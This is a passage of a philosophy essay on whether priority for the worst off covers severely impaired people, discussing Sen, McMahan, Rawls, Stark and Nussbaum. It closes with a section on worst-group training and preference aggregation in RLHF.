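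Sen's cheerful man is invented, but researchers have met many people like him. For *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because outsiders tend to assume that such lives are undesirable. The result doesn't show that disability makes no difference to happiness, since nearly 46% gave a lower rating and the study didn't interview people without disabilities for comparison.

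Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence on that point. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Richard Lucas (2007) used two national panel surveys. One included 679 people who became disabled, with an average of about seven years of data both before and after onset, and the other included 272. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated a larger recovery, with people regaining between 30% and 50% of the happiness they lose, depending on how severe the disability is.

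These surveys relied largely on people's satisfaction with their lives, which is a judgement and may differ from how they feel from hour to hour. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their mood at intervals during a week, and found no clear difference. Dialysis is not a typical disability, but the result suggests the gap may be smaller for felt happiness than for satisfaction. A prioritarian who goes by happiness would probably still give disabled people some extra weight on average. That weight would be less than outsiders expect, and the many disabled people who are content would get none.

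All of this evidence comes from people who can answer questions, and most of it concerns disabilities acquired after birth. Self-reports are less reliable among people with intellectual disabilities. Carol Sigelman and colleagues (1981), in *When in Doubt, Say Yes*, found that many of them agreed with both of two contradictory statements. People with the most severe disabilities usually can't report at all, so researchers ask a parent or carer to answer for them. Robert Cummins (2002), in *Proxy Responding for Subjective Well-Being*, reviewed studies that compared the two kinds of report and concluded that a proxy's rating is not a valid substitute for the person's own.

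The disability paradox suggests that observers underestimate how happy disabled people are, which is a reason for caution about proxies. A devoted parent could also overestimate a child's happiness. There is no good measurement of felt happiness for the people whose claims philosophers dispute most, so a prioritarian who relied on felt happiness would have to guess.

### Objective goods and Sen's capability measure

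An objective list theory of well-being seems to give a clearer answer. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan considers people whose psychological capacities and potential are no higher than a chimpanzee's. He argues that they cannot have goods such as close relationships based on mutual understanding, difficult achievements, knowledge and aesthetic appreciation. To separate the effect of the impairment from the effect of society, he compares how well off they and everyone else would be if each group lived in the best conceivable environment for it. If these goods really are part of a good life, a gap in well-being would remain.

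A hedonist could deny that the least capable are the worst off. If well-being is just pleasure, and they can feel as much physical pleasure as anyone, they could in principle be as well off as anyone. McMahan points out that some animals could then be as well off too. He thinks the arguments against hedonism are decisive, and doubts that even the most contented life without the higher capacities is as good as a modestly good life with them. He says most of us wouldn't trade a fixed number of ordinary years for any number of years of the contented life.

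That is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who answers the question already has the higher capacities and is imagining losing them, and people without disabilities are poor judges of how disabled people feel. A life without knowledge or achievement may still lack something important, but that judgement depends on which goods are on the list and who can enjoy them. Eva Kittay notes that some people with severe intellectual disabilities show unmistakable signs of appreciating music. McMahan replies that if no animal can appreciate music, those people may not belong to the group he is discussing.

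An objective list theory of well-being doesn't automatically place Sen's cheerful man among the worst off either. He can have friends, knowledge and interesting work, and he has more enjoyment than most people. Unless being able to get about is on the list, he may be better off than a gloomy person who can walk.

According to Sen, the other measures leave out whether a person can do certain basic things, such as move about, meet their nutritional needs, be clothed and sheltered, and take part in the life of the community. The man's cheerfulness changes how he reacts to his situation but doesn't enable him to move about. On Sen's capability measure, he is therefore still badly off and has a claim to help, even though the help is expensive, he is content, and he has the same primary goods as other people.

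The capability measure can be combined with different rules for distributing resources. Sen notes that one could equalise basic capabilities, apply leximin to them, or allocate resources by how much they would add to those capabilities, much as a utilitarian does with utility. Only a rule that gives weight to people's levels of capability guarantees that the man's low position strengthens his claim. If enabling him to move about costs far more than teaching several other people to read, someone maximising total capability would teach the others to read.

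Ranking people overall also requires deciding how much each capability counts. Sen calls this a serious problem and says the weights will depend partly on a society's conventions. The choice of weights matters less for people with the most severe impairments, because someone who can do none of the things on the list ranks last on any set of weights. Of the measures considered so far, Sen's does most to connect low capability with a strong claim, because it counts a lack of ability as a disadvantage in its own right. Sen offered it only as a partial guide to the part of morality concerned with equality, and did not think happiness was irrelevant.

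### McMahan on misfortune

Even if severely impaired people have a low level of well-being, they may not be badly off in the sense that matters to justice. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, argues for this about people with severe cognitive impairments present from around conception, whom he describes as lacking self-consciousness and "almost entirely unresponsive to their environment and to other people". He doesn't apply the argument to mild or moderate impairments. It can be set out as follows:

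1. People in this group have capacities like those of some animals, and so a similarly limited range of well-being.
2. A dog with a low level of well-being is not badly off for that reason. It may be flourishing.
3. What gives an individual a special claim under a principle such as priority is therefore a low level of "fortune", which is well-being judged against some standard.
4. The right standard is the well-being made possible by the highest capacities that the individual has ever had, or was born with the potential to develop.
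5. Someone severely impaired from birth can do well by that standard.
6. So the impairment doesn't make this person unfortunate, and a principle such as priority provides no special claim to compensation for it.

Most people would question premise 4. They would compare a severely impaired human with what is normal for humans, and a dog with what is normal for dogs, so only the human would count as unfortunate. McMahan's main counterexample to this standard is a chimpanzee that scientists engineer to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. Brain damage then returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. It is doing fine by the standard of its species, yet it has plainly suffered a misfortune. If enhanced chimpanzees bred until they outnumbered the ordinary ones, the ordinary ones would become unfortunate by the same standard, although nothing in their lives had changed.

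The human norm has also changed over time. In his later essay, McMahan notes that the earliest humans may have had minds closer to those of present-day apes than to ours. How unfortunate a severely impaired person is today would then depend on which generations we include in the norm. Adjusting the norm for age does not help either, because decline is normal in extreme old age, so we could no longer call it a misfortune.

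McMahan develops his own standard for judging how fortunate someone is by considering people who lose capacities. If a stroke reduced Bertrand Russell to the mental level of a contented dog, he would be terribly unfortunate, so the standard has to include capacities that someone used to have. An infant whose brain is damaged before it has developed much is also unfortunate, so the standard has to include potential.

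McMahan himself raises a difficulty for this account. Two infants are in the same mental state, with no prospect of progress. One has suffered brain damage and the other has been impaired from the start. On his account, only the first is unfortunate. He replies that if doctors could bring just one of them up to normal, repairing the damaged brain would seem more important than enlarging the other. It isn't clear how many people would agree. Either infant would gain the same future, and a hospital would find it hard to defend to the parents a choice based on how the impairments arose.

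McMahan admits that he can't say where potential ends. If surgeons learned to add the missing brain tissue, one could say that the infant impaired from birth had the potential for normal capacities all along, and was therefore unfortunate. But if they could do the same for dogs, dogs would be unfortunate too. McMahan tries to limit the relevant potential to what is already present in the individual's physical constitution, but finds no principled way to draw the line between, say, a drug that corrects a chemical deficiency and a graft of new tissue. He goes on in the hope that someone can solve the problem, and Premise 5 depends on a solution.

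Treating fortune as the fraction of possible well-being that a person actually has creates a further problem. Suppose a treatment raises a severely impaired woman's well-being from 9 out of a possible 10 to 50 out of a possible 100. Her well-being is more than five times as high, but her fortune has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. Under a rule that gave priority by fortune, she would count as worse off after the treatment than before. Leximin applied to fortune could even rank treating her below not treating her when nobody else was affected, contrary to the Pareto principle. McMahan accepts a milder version of this result, in which enhancing a person's capacities without changing how he actually lives makes him worse off.

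The main objection to using priority to correct capability-ranked concern is that measuring how badly off people are by their fortune reintroduces the ranking. If two people have the same low level of well-being, the one with lower native capacities counts as less badly off and so gets less priority. One version of status-adjusted well-being, which divides well-being by moral status, has the same effect. McMahan doesn't assume that impaired people's pleasures and pains matter less, but they still lose the extra weight that priority would have given them.

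*Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* criticises McMahan and other philosophers for discussing intellectual disability in lay terms and disregarding diagnostic criteria. If few people with a diagnosis of profound disability fit McMahan's description, his conclusion applies to few people. His argument could still hold, but it would be wrong to use its conclusion to set policy for everyone with the diagnosis.

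McMahan also considers people's claims to compensation for being worse off than others, whether or not they are unfortunate. Severely impaired people clearly have less well-being than most people. But he thinks that only individuals with certain psychological capacities have such claims, and that if animals have no claims because they lack those capacities, neither do humans with similar minds. He still thinks that we have reasons of beneficence to help severely impaired people, and indirect reasons based on respect for their families' love for them.

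In his later essay, McMahan is more generous. He suggests a principle of equality of fortune that would cover everyone, under which severely impaired people should do as well, relative to what is possible for them, as other people do relative to their own possibilities. Someone whose carers leave them bored and lonely would have a claim under this principle, but the principle would give no reason to provide anything beyond what the person's existing capacities allow.

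He also says he knows of no egalitarian or prioritarian who argues for spending disproportionate resources on severely impaired people when others would benefit more. He takes this as a sign that belief in the equal status of severely impaired people may not be deeply held. This is weak evidence, since philosophers may have failed to follow their principles through.

### Priority for animals

McMahan's second premise, that a dog is not badly off merely because its well-being is low, is attractive because without it, priority for the worst off would favour a mouse, a result Kagan found absurd. On most measures that would place severely impaired humans among the worst off, many animals are at least as badly off. A mouse, for example, has no achievements, little knowledge and no part in the life of a community.

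Peter Vallentyne worked through the implication for equality, and Nils Holtug has discussed it for priority. Vallentyne called the result that humans should transfer large amounts of resources to animals the "Problematic Conclusion", according to "If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?" in *Practical Ethics*. Pacheco Faria (2014) accepts a version of this conclusion in *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals*, holding that a consistent prioritarian has to give priority to animals' interests because animals are the worst off.

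Practical Ethics counts more than 60 billion land animals in the food industry alone, and holds that most animals' lives have negative well-being. The Atkinson formula can't be applied to well-being levels below zero. Leximin can be, and it would give every animal with a negative level priority over every human whose life is worth living.

The simplest way to avoid this is to leave animals out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits its account of prioritarianism to "all human persons", as most of the literature does, though it calls the exclusion of animals problematic. Whether the rule covers severely impaired people depends on what "persons" means. It does if every human being is a person, but it may not if a person has to be self-conscious or rational. McMahan notices the same ambiguity in Parfit's statement that benefiting "people" matters more the worse off they are.

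Limiting priority to humans would include severely impaired humans and exclude animals, but the limit needs a justification. Practical Ethics compares it to a utilitarianism that maximises well-being only on Wednesdays. McMahan accepts that we may have special reasons to favour those to whom we are related, as parents do, but regards shared species membership as a thin relation that involves no personal ties or cooperation. Limiting priority to beings with certain psychological capacities is less arbitrary but excludes any human who lacks them.

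Another approach includes animals but changes how we measure who is worst off. Vallentyne proposed judging well-being relative to cognitive capacities, a measure that he, like McMahan, calls fortune. A mouse that lives well for a mouse would then have little claim to priority. But an ordinary person at 60 out of a possible 100 would have priority over a severely impaired person at 8 out of a possible 10, despite having seven and a half times as much well-being. Practical Ethics objects that the interests of severely disabled humans would count for less than similar interests of the most able.

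The species standard that McMahan rejects would avoid that result. Under it, the impaired person, at 8 out of a possible 100 for humans, is very badly off, but a dog at 8 out of a possible 10 for dogs is not. Most people would probably want this ranking, but McMahan's example of the enhanced chimpanzees is still an objection to the standard.

Derek Parfit's work on personal identity suggests a different limit. He argued that a life matters less as a whole when its stages are less closely connected by psychological ties such as memories and plans. McMahan infers that principles giving priority to those whose lives as a whole are worst don't apply to most animals or, by the same reasoning, to severely impaired humans. This doesn't rule out giving priority to individuals who are badly off at a particular time.

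One can also deny that animals are the worst off. Crummett suggests that if our psychological capacities greatly increase our ability to flourish, they presumably also increase our ability to suffer, so the worst-off humans may be worse off than any animal. Tortured prisoners would then have priority over mice. But on the same assumption, severely impaired people would not have the highest priority, because their limited capacities protect them from the lowest levels of well-being. McMahan also thinks that such people are not generally among the very worst-off humans, but that their low level of well-being would give them priority over most people if the principle covered them.

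Priority could also be limited to disadvantages that people cause. Elizabeth Anderson and other social egalitarians object to unequal distributions when they result from, express or reinforce unjust social hierarchies. Crummett quotes Anderson's recollection that Rawls was appalled by the film *Amadeus*'s sympathy for the composer Salieri, who resents Mozart's greater talent. This limit, like any principle that sets aside natural inequalities, would exclude congenital impairments as well as the natural disadvantages of mice.

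How society treats severely impaired people would still be a matter of justice. Barclay, in *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality*, describes residential homes where staff enter bedrooms without knocking and residents miss showers and meals because there are too few carers. She cites Kieran Murphy and Eleanor Bantry-White's evaluation of more than 620 inspection reports on Irish care homes, which documented daily restrictions, isolation and neglect. Barclay argues that we can condemn such treatment without first settling whether the residents have the same moral status as everyone else. We also don't need to know how their well-being compares with other people's. This reasoning supports protecting them from mistreatment but gives no extra weight to benefits that would make up for the impairment itself.

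Giving priority to severely impaired humans but not to animals therefore requires some appeal to species. A prioritarian who finds that appeal arbitrary can accept that animals have claims and choose a moderate γ, so that cost and the size of the benefit still count. Mice would then sometimes have a stronger claim than people. Many will find this hard to believe, though *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang 2024) challenges the intuition behind Kagan's use of such cases. Accepting animals' claims still seems easier to defend than measuring by fortune, which avoids the result about mice by weakening the claims of the people whom priority was supposed to help.

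### Four people on five measures

The table ranks four people by their present situation, from the worst off (1st) to the best off. The cheerful man can't walk and has no wheelchair, but has friends and interesting work. The gourmet is healthy and has friends and work, but is miserable without caviar. The woman has had a severe cognitive impairment from birth, and a stroke has left the former professor with the same mental life as hers. Both are well cared for. Everyone except the gourmet is equally content and has what they currently want. "Objective goods" means friendship, knowledge, achievement and enjoyment. The table measures satisfied desires as a proportion of the desires each person has now, and fortune by McMahan's standard.

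| Measure | Cheerful man | Gourmet | Woman impaired from birth | Professor after stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt happiness | joint 2nd | 1st | joint 2nd | joint 2nd |
| Satisfied desires | joint 2nd | 1st | joint 2nd | joint 2nd |
| Objective goods | 4th | 3rd | joint 1st | joint 1st |
| Sen's capability measure | 3rd | 4th | joint 1st | joint 1st |
| Fortune | joint 3rd | 2nd | joint 3rd | 1st |

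## Does Rawls's difference principle cover the least capable?

Rawls counted people as badly off if they had few primary goods, a measure that is not among these five. Since he also required equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, the difference principle mostly compares people's income and wealth. It therefore protects people whose abilities earn them little. But it does nothing extra for a disabled person on an average income, and Rawls set aside people too impaired to take part in social cooperation.

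### Who are the least advantaged?

"The least advantaged" refers to a position in society, not to particular people. For simplicity, Rawls divided society into a more advantaged and a less advantaged group and asked how much the lower group would have under different economic arrangements. The people at the bottom under one arrangement may not be at the bottom under another.

Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, imagines a society that could specialise either in computing, which rewards mathematical skill, or in industry, which rewards manual dexterity. In a computing economy that follows the difference principle, mechanics have $50,000 each and mathematicians have $75,000. In an industrial economy, the figures are reversed. Whether a person's abilities leave them badly off therefore depends partly on which abilities the economy rewards.

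The difference principle also makes the lower group as well off as it can be within each economy. Rawls considered its strongest rival to be restricted utility, which aims for the highest average income provided that nobody falls below a decent minimum. In Otsuka's figures, restricted utility would give the lower group $40,000 and the upper group $100,000. The average is higher than under the difference principle, but people with less marketable abilities each get $10,000 less.

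Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents and that society should treat the distribution of talents as a common asset. Under his difference principle, talented people may earn more only if this also benefits those who have least. Among people who can work, the principle is therefore a strong correction for giving more concern to people who are more capable.

### Average income, expensive disability

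The difference principle does less for Sen's disabled man. If he and the pleasure-wizard have 100 units of income to divide, and the division doesn't affect the total, the principle gives each of them 50. A prioritarian with γ = 1 would do the same. If his disability instead caused a fixed shortfall of 5 units of well-being, the same prioritarian would raise his share to about 65, but the difference principle would still give him 50. As Sen put it, the principle gives him "neither more nor less" on account of his disability.

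He might get even less attention outside the example. A woman who earns an average wage and spends a third of it on carers and adapted transport isn't among the least advantaged as Rawls measures advantage, although a neighbour with a lower wage may have more to live on.

Rawls wrote in 1975 that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answered in his lecture that hard cases do exist, and that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argued that the problem extends beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, work and body size. He saw an element of "fetishism" in treating goods themselves as the advantage, rather than the relation between the goods and the person who has them.

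Rawls had a good reason to avoid measuring well-being directly. He held people responsible for their own ends, so in his view someone who needs champagne to be content has no claim to extra income. But this argument doesn't extend to disability, because needing a wheelchair isn't an end anyone has chosen.

Rawls also partly answered Sen by leaving provision for illness and accidents to a later stage of the theory, when legislators know how common they are and what treatment costs. Lim, in *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice*, explains that for Rawls medical care is most urgent when it lets people resume their lives as cooperating members of society. A worker with a broken back would have a strong claim to surgery and rehabilitation. It is much less clear what Rawls could offer someone who would be unable to cooperate even with treatment.

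### The full-cooperation assumption

Rawls assumed that all citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". He put aside, for the time being, permanent disabilities so severe that they prevent people from cooperating in the usual sense. The choosers in his original position therefore know that nobody they represent has such a disability, and the difference principle they choose applies only to people who can cooperate. The least advantaged might be cleaners on low wages, but they would not include a man with a severe brain injury and no income.

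The philosopher Cynthia Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, tries to identify whom Rawls leaves out. Children and retired people are covered, because they will cooperate or already have. Rawls probably didn't mean to exclude people who use wheelchairs either, since ramps and lifts enable them to take part. Stark thinks he meant to exclude adults who couldn't take part even in a society committed to accommodating them. Rawls thought it obvious that we have a duty towards all human beings, however severe their disabilities, but Stark notes that he didn't say whether this was a duty of justice.

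He made the assumption partly for simplicity, so that he could settle the clearest case first and then see whether the theory could be extended. It also helped him answer the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had pointed out that strict priority for the worst off could require extremely expensive medical procedures that keep a few people barely alive, with little satisfaction, while reducing everyone else to poverty. Harsanyi raised similar counterexamples. Rawls replied that, under his assumption, no citizen has needs of that kind.

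The exclusion is hard to undo, because absolute priority for the worst off seems reasonable partly when the people with the most expensive needs are left out of the comparison. A prioritarian can include them because prioritarianism gives the worst off only limited priority. If γ = 1, raising someone's well-being from 2 to 2.1 is worth a total loss of about 1 unit to people at 20. Under maximin, the same gain would be worth any loss that didn't bring those people below the person being helped.

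### Hume, reciprocity and the moral powers

The idea that a being must have some minimum of ability to be owed justice is much older than Rawls. David Hume imagined creatures that were rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. On his view, people accept rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and the strong have no use for rules that protect those they can dominate. The contract theorist David Gauthier similarly held that people whose care costs more than they could ever produce are not party to the moral relationships his theory supports.

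In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls followed Hume in listing rough equality of ability among the circumstances in which justice applies. He doesn't mention this condition in the corresponding passage of *Political Liberalism*, but Stark argues in *Contractarianism and cooperation* (2009) that his assumption of full cooperation by all citizens has a very similar effect there.

Rawls's theory differs from Hume's, though. Suppose that Mary and Marty will share $100 if they can agree on how to divide it. Marty is desperate and Mary doesn't much care, so she gets $75. Both gain, but Rawls would deny that the division is just, because it reflects her stronger bargaining position. He said that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. His veil of ignorance prevents such bargaining by hiding people's talents from them. As Stark points out, choosers who don't know their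 own abilities can agree on principles whether or not those abilities are roughly equal. Rawls's theory therefore doesn't need Hume's condition of rough equality, and it leaves out people who can't cooperate only because Rawls stipulates it.

Rawls wanted to preserve reciprocity, the idea that everyone who does their part in a cooperative scheme should benefit from it. Brian Barry found this hard to reconcile with Rawls's views on talent. If natural endowments are morally arbitrary, a severe disability is surely the clearest case of an undeserved disadvantage that society should not make worse.

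Stark answers that differences in talent are arbitrary only among people who can contribute. A lorry driver has no claim to a larger share than a nursery worker, but whether someone can contribute at all is morally relevant, because failing to compensate people for their contributions would exploit them. This explains well why contributors are owed a share, but it doesn't show that other people are owed nothing, and Stark doesn't think it does.

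Rawls based a different condition on two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. In one passage he said that having both to a minimum degree is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society. Elsewhere he also required the physical abilities needed for cooperation. Someone with a severe spinal injury may have both moral powers and still be unable to cooperate. Stark sees a tension because such a person is owed a justification for the principles of justice but has no representative when the parties choose them.

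People therefore need a certain level of capability before the difference principle applies to them. Critics object that thresholds of moral status are arbitrary, and the same objection can be made to any threshold of this kind. This one also creates an especially large difference in treatment, since a very poor person just above it has absolute priority over everyone richer, while someone equally poor and only slightly less able has no claim under the principle.

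### Does the principle need reciprocity?

In his late book *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls based much of his case for the difference principle on reciprocity. He started from an equal division of income, which would require very high taxes on high earners. As taxes fall, people produce more, and at first both the better off and the worse off gain. Beyond a certain point, further cuts benefit the better off at the expense of the worse off. Rawls thought reciprocity meant stopping at that point, which is where the difference principle is satisfied.

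Otsuka argues that this doesn't work, because restricted utility also leaves both groups better off than equal division would. If reciprocity means mutual gain, it favours neither principle. Rawls gets his result by starting with the highest taxes and stopping as soon as the two groups' interests conflict, but he gives no reason for considering the options in that order. If we start with restricted utility instead, moving to the difference principle makes one group worse off.

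Otsuka thinks a better argument compares the complaints of individuals. In his example, members of the lower group can ask why they should lose $10,000 so that people who would be ahead of them anyway can gain another $25,000. He considers how low a person's income is, how much more they could have had, and how far they are behind others. He concludes that, on a plausible view of how taxes affect production, the balance of complaints supports the difference principle.

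Although Otsuka's paper is not about disability, his argument makes the full-cooperation assumption harder to defend. A person can complain of being badly off without having contributed anything. Otsuka draws on T. M. Scanlon, who held that we can address a justification to any being that feels pain, even one that can't understand it. Scanlon's test would include nearly all severely impaired people and many animals.

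This wider scope would probably weaken the priority given to the worst off. Otsuka also counts what better-off people stand to lose, and he accepts that the case for the difference principle depends on economic facts. If a treatment cost a lot and helped its recipient very little, other people's complaints against paying for it might be stronger than the recipient's complaint against going without it. Weaker priority seems a reasonable compromise for including everyone, but the principle would no longer be the one Rawls defended.

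### Dropping the assumption later

Stark's own proposal changes less of Rawls's theory. In that theory, the parties first choose principles in the original position and then write a constitution that puts them into effect. Stark would keep the full-cooperation assumption at the first stage and drop it at the second. When writing the constitution, the parties would then have to consider that they might be unable to cooperate. She thinks they would guarantee a social minimum covering needs such as food, shelter, clothing and transport, and make it as high as the difference principle allows. Any parties who turned out to represent people without the moral powers would be acting as trustees.

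The man with the brain injury would have a secure claim to support, and the limit set by the difference principle would protect other citizens from Arrow's extreme cases. But the most important decisions come before anyone considers him. Elizabeth Edenberg and Marilyn Friedman object that this gives severely impaired people a second-class status. Stark had anticipated a similar complaint and replied that the principles are provisional, and that the parties might have to revise them if an economy run on them couldn't pay for adequate care.

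It is also unclear how the limit would work. Suppose taxes can raise at most 30 units, because higher rates would discourage work, and both low-paid workers and people who can't work depend on this money. If the difference principle requires making the workers as well off as possible, they should get all 30. Stark can't intend that, so the principle must determine only how much to raise. Rawls left legislators to balance the different demands on such funds, and Stark doesn't say how much weight they should give to people who can't cooperate.

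Lim finds a related gap in Rawls's social minimum, which counts as adequate if it enables citizens to exercise their rights, cooperate with others and pursue their conceptions of the good. This standard doesn't help decide what is adequate for someone who will never be able to cooperate or form a conception of the good. Making the minimum "as high as possible" doesn't settle the question either, because the highest possible provision might still be inadequate.

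One response is to count more people as meeting the original standard. Christie Hartley argues that cooperation includes housework, voting and taking part in relationships, and Lim agrees that Stark should count many more disabled people as cooperators. That lowers the threshold but leaves some people below it. Lim also considers having the parties represent guardians, who are often among the least advantaged because caring leaves them with less time, less money and fewer chances of employment. But guardians can ask for too much or do too little. We would need a standard of adequate care to refuse one who demands endless expensive treatment, or to stop one who feeds a disabled person but keeps him in a cage.

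Lim doubts that people with different views of the good life could agree on such a standard. A standard of good health, for example, might require treating someone in a persistent vegetative state until their body failed. The objection is convincing in cases like that but seems too pessimistic in less extreme ones. Almost everyone would condemn the guardian with the cage, whatever their conception of the good. A standard that ruled out pain, confinement and neglect would be useful but incomplete, because we couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on improving a life beyond that point.

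### Changing the original choice

Stark kept the assumption in the original position because she thought that without it the parties would still choose the difference principle, which would then ignore both contribution and special needs. Lim replies that parties who considered contribution and special needs relevant would choose a different principle.

Richardson (2006), in *Rawlsian social-contract theory and the severely disabled*, describes the initial choice in three ways, each matched with a set of principles for people at every level of disability. One set is a simple extension of Rawls's principles, another is close to what the philosopher Martha Nussbaum recommends, and the third is a hybrid. He also argues that reciprocity is not an independently essential part of Rawls's mature theory.

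If he is right, the idea of a social contract doesn't force us to exclude people who can't cooperate, but it doesn't determine what we should give them either. A philosopher can get any of Richardson's three sets of principles by describing the choice in a suitable way, and then has to defend that description on other grounds. The simple extension would also have to deal with Arrow's objection, because the comparison would now include the people with the most expensive needs.

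### Guaranteeing basic capabilities first

Another repair would keep the difference principle for income but add a guarantee that takes priority over it. Rawls went some way towards this by making a social minimum for basic needs a constitutional essential, which a just constitution must secure. According to Lim, however, Rawls wanted those needs met so that citizens could understand and exercise their rights and liberties. That would justify helping a disabled woman get to a polling station, but it gives no clear reason to help someone who could never understand what voting is.

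Sen's basic capabilities would be a better starting point. If the guarantee covered these, the disabled man could claim a wheelchair even if he was cheerful and had an average income, and someone who couldn't cooperate could claim food, shelter and help moving about. This change deals with both gaps more directly than any other that keeps the difference principle.

The weakness of guaranteeing everyone a level of basic capabilities is that some people can't reach it, however much is spent. If the guarantee had absolute priority, bringing them slightly closer to that level could use up all the available resources. To avoid this, society would have to decide when a small improvement in someone's basic capabilities no longer justifies the loss to other people. Sen never claimed that basic capabilities should have absolute priority, and a prioritarian weighting of them would provide a limit.

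### Leaving the contract behind

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues that we should give up the social contract altogether. Stark (2009) sets out Nussbaum's reasons in *Respecting Human Dignity*. Only rational agents can make a contract, and the parties are supposed to represent citizens, so the theory marginalizes people who lack rational agency. Appointing trustees for these people doesn't satisfy Nussbaum, because their interests would then count only because people who can reason care about them.

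Nussbaum starts instead from human dignity, which she believes we have as needy animals as well as rational beings. She lists ten capabilities, in a sense close to Sen's. They include living a life of normal length, moving freely from place to place, having attachments to others and planning one's own life. She argues that governments must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each, whether or not that person contributes anything, and that more of one capability doesn't make up for too little of another.

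Nussbaum still wants citizens to be able to accept the list for their own reasons, and says that reasonable people with different world views could all do so. Stark objects that people with severe cognitive impairments can't take part in that agreement either. If reasonable citizens endorse the list on their behalf, those citizens are acting as the trustees Nussbaum rejected. I think this is a fair criticism of how Nussbaum justifies the list, but a weaker criticism of the list itself, because the list gives severely impaired people their own entitlements regardless of who endorses it. Someone who doesn't object to trustees could keep the list and justify it through a contract.

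*Disability and Contractual Expectations*, which summarises a book on severe intellectual disability and the social contract, also criticises the contract tradition. It argues that the tradition at best has a gap, and that philosophers should give ideals of care and trusteeship due weight alongside contractual ones. At worst, it argues, the tradition helps to create and oppress the "disabled subject".

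Nussbaum's threshold faces the same difficulty as a guarantee of basic capabilities, since some people will never be able to plan their own lives. On Stark's reading, each person is entitled to use the capacity for practical reasoning to the extent that they have it. That is more realistic, but it resembles McMahan's suggestion that people should do well relative to what is possible for them, which gives no reason to expand what is possible. And if a government can't bring everyone up to the threshold at once, it has to decide whom to help first. Priority for the worst off could guide that decision, using Nussbaum's list instead of income to identify them.

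## What happens when a machine learning system is trained for its worst-off group?

Machine learning researchers have applied the idea of helping the worst off first to training models. They divide the people or examples a model handles into groups, and train the model to reduce its error on whichever group currently has the highest error. This worst-group objective is maximin applied to groups instead of persons. Standard training minimises the average error, which can leave a small group with a very high error.

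### Why training on the average fails small groups

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, describe an extreme case in which an assistant serves two groups with completely different preferences, one with 99% of its users and the other with 1%. To maximise total welfare, its designers would have to fit it entirely to the larger group. People in the smaller group could then make worse choices with the assistant than without it.

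Suppose every question has two possible answers, the two types always disagree about which is better, and a person's well-being is the share of questions on which they get the answer they prefer. If the majority always gets its way, average well-being is 0.99. Under maximin, each type gets its preferred answer half the time, so everyone's well-being is 0.5. Prioritarian functions fall in between. At γ = 1, the minority gets its preferred answer 1% of the time, which equals its share of the population. At γ = 2 it gets 9%, and at γ = 5 it gets 29%.

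*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two models. The first does better than the second on common preferences and worse, by the same amount, on rare ones. Training on the average favours the first model whenever rare preferences make up less than half of the total, however poor its results on them are. If a group is 1% of the population, training on the average will favour a change even if each member of the group loses almost 99 times as much as each other person gains.

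Language models add a further problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. They usually use one reward model for everybody, so an answer gets the same score whoever is asking.

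Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, the scores rank answers as the Borda count does, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The Borda count is a voting rule that favours whatever is most likely to beat a randomly chosen alternative. This isn't always bad for minorities, because the rule tends to rank answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable above ones that some people love and others hate.

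But the next stage of training can magnify a small majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both equally often. Under the standard formula, the trained model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time if the pressure towards high scores is set at 1, and 98% of the time if it is set at 10. Many developers also replace split votes with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, which discards the disagreement.

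Pooling people's comparisons can also hide a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled comparisons, every answer beats every other exactly half the time, so nothing distinguishes B. Developers who keep track of which half made each comparison can see that B leaves everyone at ½, while A and C each leave half the population at 0. They still need a rule that takes this difference into account, because all three answers have the same average value and a utilitarian would be indifferent between them.

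Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how a pooled reward model becomes less accurate for a group as that group's share of the users shrinks. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was twice the size of the other, it predicted 73% of the majority's choices and 49% of the minority's. At ten to one, the figures were 72% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the minority.

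A developer who checked only the average accuracy across all users would have missed this, because that average is about 69% at both one to one and ten to one.

### Raising the weight on the worst group

The usual algorithm comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who call the approach group distributionally robust optimisation. Its goal is

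min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

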